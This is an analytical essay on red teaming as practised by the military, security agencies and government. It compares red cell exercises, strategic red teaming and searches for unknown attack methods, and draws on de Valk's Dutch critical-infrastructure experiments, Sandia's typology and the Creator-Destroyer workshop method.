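# Red teaming for unknown threats, and how it differs from red cell exercises and strategic red teaming

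## What an unknown threat is, and three exercises that share the name red teaming

Red teaming is authorised work in which people act as attackers so that defenders can learn from it. Armed forces use it on war plans, companies on their computer networks, governments on airports and power grids, and AI developers on their models. These exercises have different aims. Some test whether a defence holds against an attack the defenders already have in mind. In others, a team plays out an enemy's whole campaign against a plan. Others search for attack methods that nobody on the defending side has identified, so the searchers have no list they can use to check whether they have finished.

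An imaginary museum keeps medieval manuscripts on its second floor. It has cameras, night guards, an alarm line to the police and a loading bay at the back. A consultant and the head of security have walked through the building and listed the attacks they expect: a break-in through the roof, a smash-and-grab raid during opening hours, and a bribed guard. They have a countermeasure for each.

Suppose the director now orders a red cell exercise. Three people carrying a letter of authority try to get in through the loading bay on an ordinary Tuesday night, without the guards' knowledge. They reach the stairs before a guard stops them. Afterwards they hand over a short report on which door failed, when the alarm went off and how long the guard took to arrive. The director can tell from the report whether the defences worked.

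Strategic red teaming would take longer and would probably happen around a table. The museum might be planning to close for a year and move its collection across the city. One team plays a criminal organisation with a buyer, money, an insider at the removal firm and plenty of time. Another plays the museum, the police and the insurers. The criminals make a move, the museum team responds, and the criminals adapt. At the end, the director gets an account of where the relocation plan failed, how the criminals got round each countermeasure, and which parts of the plan need rewriting.

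To search for unknown threats, the director would gather a mixed group, perhaps a conservator, an electrician, a student and a former burglar, give them the consultant's list and ask what is missing from it. Nobody assigns them a particular way in to test. After some days they notice that the staff have standing orders to carry the manuscripts down to a basement store whenever the humidity in the gallery goes wrong, and that anyone with a stolen password can change the humidity over the internet. A thief could use this to get the staff to move the manuscripts out of the gallery, without having to break its locks. The group checks that the humidity controls respond and that the store has only an ordinary lock, then writes the method down. At the end, it gives the director a list of such methods, each with a note on whether it would work.

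### Purpose first, form second

In a red cell exercise, a small team plays the attacker against a particular site, system or plan, usually to test existing defences. In strategic red teaming, a team plays a whole adversary, with its aims, forces and assault scenarios, against a plan or a way of fighting. Red teaming for unknown threats produces a list of workable attack methods that the defenders had not identified. Dutch writers call an attack method the "adversary's modus operandi".

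Not everyone uses these terms this way. Giliam de Valk (2018), in *Critical Infrastructure and the Unknown*, uses "Red Team" as the umbrella term for both strategic red teaming and red cell exercises. He sorts the exercises by purpose: making an organisation's staff aware of a danger, developing standard operating procedures, or learning of attack methods that the organisation's own assessment left out. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms*, by contrast, has a single entry for "Red Team / Red Cell", meaning whoever acts as the surrogate adversary in an exercise. *Playing the Bad Guy*, a study of four American red teams, found two basic types with a hybrid between them, and a need for common terms and standards.

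De Valk's classification is more useful because the form of an exercise is a poor guide to what it will produce. The three people at the loading bay and the group that found the humidity controls might be the same people with the same tools. Most exercises in de Valk's own experiments on Dutch critical infrastructure looked like upgraded red cell exercises, but their main purpose was to find methods that an earlier official assessment had missed.

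The purpose of an exercise still sets some limits on its form. Someone who wants to know whether the loading bay is secure can reasonably tell the team to attack it, but the same instruction would ruin a search for unknown methods. De Valk and Goldbach (2020) argue in *Towards a robust β research design* that such a search has to start from the attacker and the attack method, and that an organisation which fixes the target in advance works against the nature of the technique. Their example is Mumbai in 2008, where the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked several places in the city. A team told to attack one building at a time could not have come up with that. They want red teams to set their own agenda and research questions.

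### Known and unknown, in two directions

To explain what makes a threat unknown, de Valk first separates threats from risks. A risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, which analysts work out from past and present data. A threat is an undesirable event that an opponent could bring about. If no attacker has ever used a method, there is no record from which to estimate a probability, and de Valk considers risk calculation useless for real innovations. He uses a cruder test instead, scoring a method 1 if an opponent could use it and 0 if not. Every possible method gets the same score, so the museum would still need another way to decide whether to fix the humidity controls before the roof.

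De Valk and Onno Goldbach, an analyst in the Dutch army, then built a matrix from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld. In February 2002 Rumsfeld, the American Secretary of Defense, told reporters that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The matrix separates two questions, whether we have the facts and whether we know a way to retrieve them. In the names of its four fields, the first word refers to the way of retrieval and the second to the facts. The museum could fill them in as follows.

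| | Known facts | Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known way of retrieving them | Known-known: guards pass the gallery every forty minutes, according to the logbook | Known-unknown: nobody has timed the route from the loading bay to the gallery, but a stopwatch would do it |
| Unknown way of retrieving them | Unknown-known: the ticket records include the visits of someone studying the cameras, but nobody knows what pattern to look for | Unknown-unknown: the humidity method, before the group came across it |

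Each field requires different work. In the known-known field, analysts question what they believe. De Valk and Goldbach give the example of a die, which lands on one with a probability of one in six unless somebody in an illegal casino has tampered with it. The museum might find that its guards sign the logbook in advance. In the known-unknown field, analysts use an established technique to get a missing fact. For example, airport security staff work out the steps by which a terrorist would prepare an attack, list the suspicious signs of each step, and question passengers who show them. The unknown-known field is missing from Rumsfeld's remark. Here the data already exist, often in separate databases, but nobody has done the search that would make sense of them. West Germany's federal police worked this way in the 1970s, when they searched records to find the hiding places of the Red Army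 Faction.

That leaves the unknown-unknown field, for which there are hardly any techniques. De Valk and Goldbach propose an experiment in which an organisation asks a group of people to carry out an authorised attack on it and sees what the attack reveals. The method of attack may be new only to the field in question. For example, British soldiers developed a way of patrolling in which a small unit moves out of sight of the main body. De Valk and Goldbach suggest that terrorists who copied it could probably neutralise a series of routine police road blocks. A red team that thought of this first would give the police time to arrange their road blocks differently.

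The Dutch scheme differs slightly from Rumsfeld's, in which the categories depend on awareness and an unknown unknown is something we do not know that we do not know. In the Dutch scheme, an unknown unknown is a threat for which both the facts and the way to obtain them are unknown, and a defender might be aware of such a gap. The museum's head of security may well suspect that clever thieves have ideas missing from the list, but the suspicion does not help in finding those ideas.

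An organisation can deal with three of the fields side by side, but de Valk and Goldbach advise leaving the unknown-unknown experiments until that analysis is complete. They warn that the experiments will otherwise go on indefinitely. A museum, for example, can time the route from its loading bay without a former burglar's advice. The red team should work on the residual threat, which is whatever an attacker could still do after the defenders have made their own assessment and taken their own measures.

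### False alarms and misses

A team that searches in this way can list a method that would fail in practice, which is a false alarm, or overlook one that would succeed, which is a miss. Statisticians use α and β for the chances of these two kinds of error. De Valk describes α as the chance of wrongly concluding that there is a significant relationship between phenomena, and β as the chance of failing to discover a weak relationship that does exist. For a red team, α is the false alarm rate and β is the miss rate.

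Suppose there are 200 conceivable ways to steal a manuscript from the museum, of which 10 would work. A strict team accepts a method only when it has a convincing case that it would work, while a loose team accepts anything that looks half plausible.

| | Strict team | Loose team |
|---|---|---|
| Methods accepted | 6 | 48 |
| Accepted, and would work | 4 | 9 |
| Accepted, but would fail | 2 | 39 |
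| Would work, but overlooked | 6 | 1 |
| Miss rate β | 6/10 = 0.6 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| False alarm rate α | 2/190 ≈ 0.01 | 39/190 ≈ 0.21 |

The loose team has missed only one workable theft, while the strict team has missed six. Ordinary research standards would still favour the strict team, because only 2 of its 6 findings are wrong, compared with 39 of the loose team's 48. But the museum can send somebody to test all 48 suggestions and discard the ones that fail, whereas it can't test a method nobody has suggested. The longer list requires 42 more checks than the strict team's and yields five more real methods, a little over eight extra checks for each. If a check takes an afternoon and the museum could lose a ninth-century gospel book in a theft, the extra checks are worth the time.

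A low miss rate (β) is useful only if someone has the resources to check the list of methods the team accepts. A team that accepted all 200 methods would have a miss rate of zero but would have told the museum nothing. If each check means shutting down part of a power station, for example, the strict team may be the better choice.

De Valk and Goldbach distinguish science from intelligence work by the error each mainly tries to avoid. Scientists want to explain things and keep false relationships out of their theories, so they guard mainly against a high α. Intelligence analysts want above all not to miss a threat, so they must guard against a high β. Yet many of their techniques come from science, and nobody has adapted them to this purpose. They call the result a "β gap". An analyst using these techniques reaches a well-supported conclusion sooner and feels more in control of the case,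 but may miss more than before without noticing. De Valk therefore defines his own red teaming as an experiment to lower β by identifying threats from the unknown-unknown field and determining whether each is possible (1) or not (0).

Nobody can calculate the β in this definition for a real case. The miss rates in the table are out of 10, the number of methods that would work, which we know only because the example is invented. A real museum with the loose team's list would know, after all the checks, that 9 methods work, but not whether the team had missed one more or fifty. If a second team then found the tenth method, the museum would learn that the first team had missed at least one in ten, but still wouldn't know whether there was an eleventh. Later discoveries can show that a miss rate was higher than people thought, but no amount of checking can show that it has reached zero.

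Practitioners have run into the same obstacle. In *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), course material from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the section on counting vulnerabilities stops at Rumsfeld's remark. A few slides later the course advises, "If unknowns can't be counted, count the known", by which it means protections, such as the number of security layers. But it warns that the relationship between known protections and unknown weaknesses can't be measured either. So a claim that an exercise lowered β amounts to a claim that it found workable methods missing from the earlier list. Such a finding is good evidence of progress, but we can learn little from it about what is left.

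### Where the name comes from

Mark Mateski's *Red teaming* (2009) quotes an explanation that traces the term to American military war games during the Cold War, in which the blue team was traditionally the United States and the red team was the Soviet Union. The term dates from the early 1960s, but the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) points out that the practice is much older. Between 1923 and 1935, for instance, the US Naval War College played a series of games which demonstrated that aircraft carriers could act independently of the battle fleet, and the results influenced what the navy bought. The term later spread from the armed forces to computer security. The US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as a group with authority to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic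 now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). Mateski collected nine definitions of the term and thought every red team had a slightly different one.

### Three roles and eight types

Two American bodies have tried to classify the kinds of red teaming. One is the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, which set up a task force on the subject. The task force's 2003 report distinguishes three roles for a red team, which may act as a surrogate adversary or competitor, as a devil's advocate, or as a source of judgment independent of the organisation's normal processes.

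The surrogate adversary is the familiar role. The army keeps permanent "opposing forces" at its training centres for troops to fight, and other teams attack computer systems. A devil's advocate criticises the organisation's assumptions and perhaps offers alternatives, without having to play anybody. A commission under Rumsfeld did this in 1998 when it looked at the same data on foreign missiles as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions. Independent judgment mostly means a board of experienced outsiders who a leader can try out ideas on. In Britain, red teaming now mainly means challenging an organisation's thinking. Much of the Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers techniques for countering cognitive bias in decision-making, which people can use without imagining an attacker.

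The board also separated three levels of red teaming by what the team challenges. A strategic team challenges an organisation's assumptions and visions, an operational team its war plans and force postures, and a tactical team its units in training and programmes in development. A strategic team in this sense may be a group of advisers who help a chief executive reorganise a company. Such work has little in common with strategic red teaming as defined above, in which somebody must play the enemy.

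None of the three roles is specifically a search for unknown attack methods, but the Defense Science Board describes two programmes that come close. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a security programme for its ballistic missile submarines, to identify weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. The board classes the programme as a surrogate adversary, but notes that the team did not have to think and behave as an adversary might. It had more freedom to look for technical means of finding or attacking the submarines, and judged them by physical principles and operational realities, leaving aside cultural and political differences. That freedom protects a team from a common failing of surrogate adversaries, which is to portray the enemy as a mirror image of their own side, because whether a given method can detect a submarine does not depend on the Soviet navy's habits.

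The other programme began after an earlier task force worried in 1992 that missile defence planners were neglecting simple countermeasures. For each mission the organisers brought together about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, chosen because they lacked special expertise. The organisers gave them no classified information about the American system and asked them to design ways of defeating it, and often to build them. The teams worked with ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics. By 2003 they had completed more than a dozen missions and produced working countermeasures, and several of their devices had flown in actual tests. Even so, the board could not tell whether the programme had much affected missile defence. It thought the Defense Department's general record with red teams was "mixed at best".

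Sandia National Laboratories classifies red teaming by type of assessment. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (2007), by Robbins, Clem and two other Sandia staff, defines red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes, where "adversary-based" means taking account of an adversary's goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means. Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) describes eight types in enough detail to judge how much room each leaves for surprises.

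| Type | What the team does | Room for surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Design assurance | Works with developers on a system, often while it is still a prototype or a set of documents | Much: the team should consider adversaries beyond those on the original list |
| Gaming | Develops an adversary's scenarios interactively in a simulated setting | Much: the players explore |
| Analytical | Maps an adversary's possible courses of action by formal and mathematical methods | Much, within what the model can represent |
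| Behavioural | Records how a specific adversary might act in a given context | Some: the adversary is fixed, the actions are open |
| Operational | Acts as a live opponent in realistic conditions | Some, but usually with less time than a real attacker has |
| Penetration testing | Tries to defeat particular security controls | Some in the route, little in the goal |
| Hypothesis testing | Confirms or rejects a stated conjecture | Little: someone has already chosen the question |
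| Benchmarking | Measures a system against a baseline | Little: results have to be comparable |

The types that give the team little room are as valuable as the others. To learn whether this year's alarm is better than last year's, an organisation needs the same attack twice, and a team that tried something different would spoil the comparison. The museum's red cell exercise is close to penetration testing, and its relocation contest is close to gaming. The search that found the humidity controls combines elements of design assurance and analytical red teaming, for which Sandia advises breadth rather than depth. Sandia says that real assessments often need such mixtures.

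*Red gaming in support of the war on terrorism* (Cook, Moore and colleagues, 2004) describes an example of exploratory red teaming, a three-day game held in Albuquerque in July 2003. Two teams played terrorist cells, one of which planned to attack the Washington subway with a radiological device. The organisers wanted to help intelligence analysts work out what a scrap of information might imply, and what else they would need to find to support or refute a suspicion. The players' role was to suggest possibilities rather than to test an existing defence.

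Robbins and colleagues also advise against paying for red teaming if an organisation has already identified its security problems or needs only a certificate of compliance. They advise against it, too, when the environment in which a system will operate is unknown. This is consistent with using red teaming to find unknown threats, because the team needs a known environment to study. The humidity method was new to the museum, and the group could find it only because the building, the standing orders and the controls were available to study.

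## The Dutch experiments on critical infrastructure

For almost ten years the Ad de Jonge Centre, which taught intelligence studies at the University of Amsterdam, ran experiments in which teams looked for ways to attack Dutch critical infrastructure. The teams regularly started from security assessments by an official body, the National Advisory Centre for Critical Infrastructure (NAVI), and tried to find what NAVI had missed. De Valk wrote his definition of red teaming, with its 1-or-0 test, for this work. He taught at the university, so his article on the experiments is partly a review of his own work.

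NAVI started in April 2007 as a temporary part of the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). Its founding decree, the ministry's *Instellingsbesluit Nationaal Adviescentrum Vitale Infrastructuur* (2008), gave it the task of advising infrastructure owners and operators on protection against deliberate human threats. NAVI had no power to make rules or inspect sites, and did not respond to attacks. According to a government factsheet, it drew on open sources and on what the Dutch intelligence service knew about terrorists' strategies and methods.

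### How NAVI ranked threats

NAVI treated risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Its guide for security managers, *Handreiking Risicoanalyse*, contains a table with 14 types of perpetrator and 52 acts, which gives 728 combinations. The perpetrators include vandals, dismissed employees, terrorists and hostile intelligence services, and the acts range from opportunistic theft to the use of a stolen nuclear explosive. Some of the combinations make no sense, and companies could add their own perpetrators and acts.

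Since it takes a long time to consider every combination of perpetrator and act, NAVI suggested starting with a quick scan. Analysts ask whether each act would serve the perpetrator's aims, whether it has happened or nearly happened before, and whether anyone seems to be preparing it or might attempt it in future. They cross out the acts that seem less relevant, then do the same for perpetrators in a similar way, perhaps ending up with a top ten or twenty combinations. For only these, they later describe how the attack would proceed, look for the path of least resistance through the defences, and estimate likelihood and impact.

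If analysts kept only the top twenty of the 728 combinations, they would discard the other 708 before anyone had worked out how an attacker might use them. They could also miss new attack methods within the twenty they kept. For example, a museum using the table would certainly keep theft by a professional criminal, which covers the humidity trick, but the analyst would still have to think of the trick while writing the scenario.

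The Ad de Jonge Centre decided not to score risks, partly because this would have repeated NAVI's work and partly because de Valk objected that past data are little guide to an attack nobody has tried. NAVI's questions covered the future as well as the past, so its quick scan did not necessarily rule out an unprecedented act, but somebody had to suspect the act first.

A decision from the same period shows how a low probability estimate can prevent further study. In December 2009 a member of parliament asked about the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics. The interior minister replied in a letter to parliament, the ministry's *Nationale Veiligheid* (2010), that there was no reason for an extra study of what such a pulse could do to critical infrastructure. The intelligence services considered it very unlikely, protection was difficult and expensive, and the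 minister did not expect a study to yield new insights. Everyone involved already knew about this threat, and it is even easier to argue that a method nobody has ever used is too improbable to study.

In NAVI's guide, likelihood depends on whether perpetrators would want to carry out an act, given the target's appeal and their chance of success, and whether they have the knowledge and means to do it. The Centre's 1-or-0 test covered only ability, so its analysts did not have to guess at motives. They still had to use their judgment, because de Valk gave a method a 1 if it was "likely" that an opponent could apply it. The answer also depends on the opponent, since a foreign intelligence service can do things that two activists with a van cannot. De Valk gives no rule for deciding such cases.

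### From anomalies to attack methods

In a series of experiments, the Centre used a two-phase procedure. In the first phase, a team worked through several structured analytic techniques, which are fixed procedures for stating and testing assumptions. One of these was Quadrant Crunching, in which analysts break the attack they expect into assumptions, reverse those assumptions, and combine the results in tables with four fields. Suppose the museum's head of security expects a thief to take a manuscript out of the gallery at night. Reversing two of the assumptions gives this table.

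| | At night | During opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the manuscript out of the gallery | The break-in through the roof | The smash-and-grab raid |
| Someone on the staff takes the manuscript out of the gallery | The bribed guard | ? |

The head of security already has countermeasures for three of the fields. The fourth looks harmless because staff have good reasons for moving manuscripts, but anyone who asks about those reasons will come across the standing orders on humidity. Analysts normally use Quadrant Crunching to generate many hypotheses from a few facts, and the Centre simplified it for this purpose.

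Another technique, CARVER + Shock, began as a way for American special forces to choose targets. The user scores each possible target for criticality, accessibility, recuperability (how well the system would recover), vulnerability, effect and recognisability. "Shock" stands for the combined health, economic and psychological impact. The US Food and Drug Administration now uses the technique to protect the food supply. In the museum, the humidity controls, which determine where the staff put the manuscripts, would score high on accessibility because anyone with a stolen password can reach them.

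The teams also listed strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and used a matrix to compare ideas by ease of execution and impact. Analysts usually apply such techniques to reach a conclusion about a case. The Centre used them only to find anomalies in the established level of security, which became the starting points for the second phase, in which the team could go in any direction. The Centre explicitly told teams to use whatever other techniques they thought useful.

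De Valk's notes on reasoning help explain why he combined the two phases. Deduction, which goes from the general to the specific, quickly produces an inventory of already identified threats and can point the team towards possible gaps, but it hardly covers real innovations. Induction, which he uses for the open-ended search, starts from particular observations and can pick up new attack methods, but it is slow and covers only a small part of the case. A team that relied on induction alone might spend weeks on one part of a power station and never look at the rest. De Valk calls these findings preliminary because he found no existing theory of how each kind of reasoning affects β.

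In later years the Centre also listed the established techniques that suited a problem, mainly to find new leads. It did the same for the security of major events, whose organisers often based their plans on past scenarios. De Valk illustrates the approach with the national power grid, which the Centre never investigated. People who have damaged the grid include airgun owners, who shot at the spacers between power lines for sport, and protesters who sabotaged lines to nuclear power stations under the name Front of Resistance Gyro Gearloose and the Little Helpers. An analyst would use one technique to rank the possible attackers, another to calculate how long the barriers around a critical location would delay them, and a third to work out which faults could cut communications in an emergency.

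The teams found some lapses without elaborate techniques. Technicians essential to an infrastructure's maintenance were complaining about their managers on social media, where an attacker looking for an insider could read the complaints. In other cases the operator had kept its information secure, but municipalities and provinces had published sensitive material on their websites, which a terrorist could have used to plan an attack.

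In October 2012, thieves stole paintings by Monet, Picasso and others from the Kunsthal, an exhibition hall in Rotterdam that had an alarm. An established technique that does not require a red team could have prevented the theft. According to *Towards a robust β research design*, the security planners should have calculated how long each barrier would delay a thief and compared the total with the time the police or guards needed to arrive.

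The Centre never had the resources to search large databases for patterns that nobody had thought to look for. De Valk thinks this could become a new branch of red teaming, and gives an example from the Dutch security company SoSecure, which keeps a database of attack methods. Thieves had been stealing copper cable from the railways. After the railway company took countermeasures, the thieves moved on to works of art in public places, and measures there displaced the thefts again. SoSecure could follow the method from one sector to another, which the victims could not have done because each would have seen only its own losses.

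### What the teams found

De Valk describes two results at some length. In one, NAVI had concluded that an infrastructure was resilient and that its most critical locations had reasonable protection. The Centre used Quadrant Crunching to question this, and found that NAVI had considered the infrastructure only as a target. Nobody had tested whether an attacker could use it to attack other infrastructure. NAVI had also implicitly assumed that an attacker would blow it up, which was not the most effective way to use it against other infrastructure. The red team then found a method that was easy to carry out. This led to a new inventory of locations to protect, and the responsible authorities took additional measures. De Valk withholds the details for security reasons.

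This is the clearest case in his article of a new attack method, and the authorities took it seriously enough to act. NAVI was already somewhat familiar with the general idea. Its guide told analysts to consider the houses near a plant that stored dangerous substances, and allowed them to include other vital organisations that depended on a company's products. The red team presumably contributed a specific way of turning the infrastructure against others, which the guide could not have supplied.

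The other result concerned a site inside the perimeter of a larger one. The larger site had a professional counter-observation team, whose job was to notice people spying on it, and the smaller site relied on this team for protection. To test this protection, the Centre assembled a few students and a football hooligan. It wanted the hooligan for his street-wise instinct and had to arrange his participation with the authorities. The Centre told the group to work from the outside inwards, map the lines of sight, and think about timing. Such a map is useful because guards have to stand where they can see a site's approaches. The amateurs identified the different rings of counter-observation and every member of the professional team, and photographed them at close range. The professionals did not notice any of the amateurs. The smaller site then introduced its own security measures.

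The students and the hooligan carried out a red cell exercise, since they tested whether a particular defence worked. They showed that the smaller site relied on a false assumption, but watching and photographing guards is hardly a new attack method. De Valk discusses both results under the known-known field, where analysts question what they believe. In the infrastructure case, too, a structured technique exposed the assumption before the red team began. Neither case therefore shows how much a red team can discover in the open-ended second phase without the first.

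Most of the experiments were upgraded red cell exercises that combined challenging existing assumptions with looking for new methods. The Centre carried out a full strategic red teaming only once. It also did not always have the freedom that he and Goldbach recommend. According to a note in their article, the authorities limited the scope of the work, and this affected the Centre.

According to de Valk, the approach uncovered vital new unknowns in nearly all the experiments. Only one infrastructure proved extremely resilient, and it had a fragmented, network-like structure with many layers. Such a structure is plausibly hard to attack, because disabling one part leaves others working. But a fragmented system is also harder to study, and a team might find nothing because it understood only a few parts. De Valk does not explain how he ruled this out.

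He does not report how many experiments there were, how many methods each produced, or how many of those methods failed on closer inspection. There are good reasons for keeping the methods secret, but the totals would have been little use to an attacker. Without them, "nearly all" could mean nine experiments out of ten or thirty out of thirty-one, and a "vital" unknown could be anything from a missing lock to a way of cutting off a city's water. The Centre also had no control group, so NAVI's own analysts might have found some of the same things if they had gone back to the same sites for another fortnight.

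The timing makes the comparison with NAVI harder still. The trade magazine Security Management, in *NAVI per 1 maart opgeheven*, reported that NAVI would close on 1 March 2010 and merge with two bodies that dealt with cybercrime and computer security. Temporary workers and freelancers filled most of its 17 full-time posts. According to Security Management's *Geen plaats voor NAVI in samenwerkingsverband*, there was not enough money for the merger, and NAVI ceased to exist. Some of its advisers continued the work in another organisation. The Amsterdam experiments went on until the Centre moved to Leiden University in 2017. If a team in 2015 found a method missing from a 2009 assessment, NAVI might have overlooked it, or the method might have become possible only in the meantime, for example because an operator had put its controls online. An operator would want to know about the method in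 either case, but NAVI would have missed it only in the first.

The Centre could have roughly estimated how many methods remained undiscovered by sending two teams separately to the same infrastructure. Suppose the first team finds eight workable methods and the second finds six, including four of the same ones. The second team has then found half of the first team's methods. If its six methods are also half of all those possible, there are about twelve in total. The two teams have found ten different methods between them, so about two are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because a method that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other. Even so, if the two lists had hardly overlapped, the authorities would have known there was much more to find.

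An operator who receives a list of methods marked 1 must also decide which to deal with first. Two techniques from the first phase, CARVER + Shock and the matrix of ease and impact, are designed for ranking. The Centre could have used them again on the confirmed methods, but De Valk does not mention that it did. In *Case Studies into the Unknown* (2019), he acknowledges that intelligence analysts have to keep both kinds of error low. This matters to an operator with a limited budget, because money spent on a false alarm cannot be spent on a real threat.

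### The Creator-Destroyer method

De Valk later worked on a very different kind of exercise with Djie Han Thung, a designer and filmmaker, and Willem Leeuwenkamp, a consultant at SoSecure. *The Creator Destroyer Method* (Thung, Leeuwenkamp and de Valk, 2024) distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric red teaming. Symmetric red teaming is military and developed from Cold War games. It helps commanders understand an opponent and avoid groupthink when they make decisions. Asymmetric red teaming is civilian, and its main purpose is to find new methods of attack on objects, people or systems and work out how to spot such attacks while they are being prepared. Symmetric red teaming is close to what this report calls strategic red teaming, and asymmetric red teaming is close to red teaming for unknown threats. The match is loose because Thung and colleagues also describe asymmetric red teaming as a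 test of existing security by simulated attack.

Thung and colleagues credit Israeli security practice with a "methodological revolution" in asymmetric red teaming. In their view, American techniques mainly assess whether a threat is real, which guards against false alarms. Israeli security officers look for suspicious signs of a known attack method. When they see one, they try to refute its connection with an attack and treat the threat as unresolved until they succeed, which guards against misses. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because Thung and colleagues count fault tree analysis among the American techniques, and engineers use fault trees to avoid overlooking possible causes of a failure.

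The new method addresses two problems with asymmetric red teaming. Handbooks recommend bringing in outsiders for a fresh view, but some organisations cannot share their secrets with them. Security professionals also tend to think rationally, which Thung and colleagues regard as a bias that can hide threats. In their method, an organisation's own staff dress up as malevolent mythical creatures and plot against the security they have designed. Thung originally devised it to help designers foresee the harmful effects of their products. An exercise takes up to two hours, and the facilitator must not interfere with the content.

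| Step | What participants do | What happened in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creating the world | Spend ten minutes building a world around their design on a round piece of cardboard | They mostly talked about the real setting |
| 2. Drawing the creature | Spend five minutes inventing a creature that lives in the forests of this world and has malignant powers | They were surprised, then began to joke and stopped worrying about the purpose |
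| 3. Making costumes | Spend ten minutes making a mask and costume | They became absorbed in the work |
| 4. Acting | Show how the creature moves and uses its powers | All but one took part, and some roared and pretended to attack |
| 5. Conspiring | Stay in character and plot together against the design | Many found it hard to stay in character, and fewer original ideas emerged |
| 6. Seven Sins cards | Draw a card with one of the deadly sins and imagine what harm this motive could do | Security coordinators discovered the "vanity" problem |
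| 7. Evaluating | Fill in a questionnaire and discuss the experience | They had a few practical ideas and felt they had taken too narrow a view before |
| 8. Reflection | Translate the creature and its powers into a credible real threat | Some succeeded, but only a few participants tried this late addition |

Sixty-eight people took part, in 13 sessions and 18 teams. Most were students: 29 of interaction or service design and 16 of applied artificial intelligence. Five were professional designers. Only 18 worked in security. Twelve of these were security coordinators for the Dutch government, and the other six came from different security institutions and were attending a course on radicalisation and terrorism. The method is intended for colleagues who work on the same design and cannot let outsiders see it. The two teams of government coordinators came closest to that situation.

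Those coordinators made the discovery that Thung and colleagues emphasise most. Someone drew the card for vanity, and the group realised that if a guest such as the prime minister visited, the head of security would want to welcome them in person, because it would be the high point of his or her career. Protocol required the head to leave this to subordinates. The person in charge would therefore be away from the post when an attack would do the most damage.

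The problem is believable, and a conventional analysis could easily miss it, because on paper the head of security is where the protocol requires. An attacker who knew of the habit could strike during the welcome. But considering the effects of vanity is an ordinary, rational exercise, and the group might have had the same idea if given the cards at a normal meeting. Thung and colleagues believe that the earlier steps had made the participants more imaginative. To test this, they would have needed a group that used only the cards.

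In the conspiring step, participants are supposed to use their creatures' powers against the security design, but they produced fewer original ideas here than before. Thung and colleagues attribute the drop to the return of rational thought. Participants may have found it easier to invent a monster than to find a weakness, since a monster can have any powers, while an attack has to work on the actual building. The eighth step addresses this difficulty by having them translate the creature into something real. However, in the one example from a security team that the article explains in detail, the idea came from the cards rather than from a creature.

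Most participants enjoyed the exercise, and almost all said it let them think more freely than any other method they had used. Some of the most sceptical became the most involved, jumping off the couch or crawling across the floor. Yet many doubted afterwards that the method was effective, and some called it unrealistic or not scientific enough. Thung and colleagues see these doubts as a sign of the bias they want to overcome. That may be true of some participants, but the doubts are also reasonable, because the trials measured how people felt about their thinking. Nobody counted the threats they identified or compared them with those from an ordinary red team session of the same length.

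### Outsiders and mixed teams

De Valk bases his advice on who should be in a red team partly on the "blind spot", an idea from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. According to this idea, observers are part of the world they look at, so their own position always distorts what they see, and they cannot correct for this by looking harder. No team can therefore eliminate residual threat, but people from different backgrounds can cover some of one another's blind spots. De Valk reports that the Centre's most successful exercises had teams with varied backgrounds and personalities, although these teams needed extra guidance to keep them together. He suggests that intelligence services also recruit more widely, for instance among sailors who have seen the darker side of the world's harbours.

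Other practitioners give similar advice. A University at Albany review of best practices in red teaming assessed the evidence for each one. For diverse teams, it lists eight sources, including British and American military handbooks, and finds consensus and anecdotes but "no empirical validation". The review also says that a red team must be free of influence, and of the appearance of influence, from people outside the exercise, and it finds the same kind of evidence for this. That is the closest the review comes to a recommendation about outsiders. An outsider may find it easier than an employee to be independent, but may also depend on the client for the next contract.

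The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because handbook writers read one another. For example, the review also lists eight sources in its entry on support from an organisation's leaders, and notes that most of them cite the Defense Science Board's 2003 report. When Albany's centre for red teaming opened, Gary Ackerman, one of its founders, called both the science and the art of the field underdeveloped, according to the university's announcement, *CART is the First Research and Education Center of its Kind*.

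Some of the review's recommendations also conflict with the Dutch practices. It recommends a clear mandate that defines the team's scope and objectives, so that the team stays focused and the organisation can judge its performance. This suits a red cell exercise, but de Valk and Goldbach want a team searching for unknown methods to choose its own questions. The review also advises team members to decide only as the adversary would, even if they can see other possibilities. A team portraying a particular enemy should do this, but a team looking for unknown methods would have to discard ideas that the enemy was unlikely to have. Participants who wear masks of imaginary forest creatures also depart from this advice. No experiment has shown which approach finds more.

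The value of a mixed team would be fairly easy to test. The Centre's experiment with the students and the hooligan is a good starting point because everyone could check whether the team had identified the professional observers. The Centre could have given a second group of students the same three instructions and sent them, without a hooligan, to a comparable site. If they had also photographed every member of the counter-observation team, the instructions or the poor quality of the professionals would explain the result.

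## Units called Red Cell: the US Navy's staged raids and the scenario writers of the CIA and Homeland Security

In the mid-1980s a small US Navy team called Red Cell staged mock terrorist attacks on naval bases to see whether the guards could stop them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security each set up a group with the same name. These later groups tried to think of things that intelligence analysts had overlooked, and did not stage physical raids.

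### The Navy's raids

In early 1984 Vice Admiral James Lyons met Richard Marcinko to discuss how complacent the Navy had become about terrorism. Marcinko had commanded SEAL Team Six, a counter-terrorist unit, until the previous summer. Lyons authorised him to form a secret unit that would stage attacks on naval installations to show how unprepared they were. The unit had fourteen members, thirteen of them from SEAL Team Six, and reported directly to Lyons.

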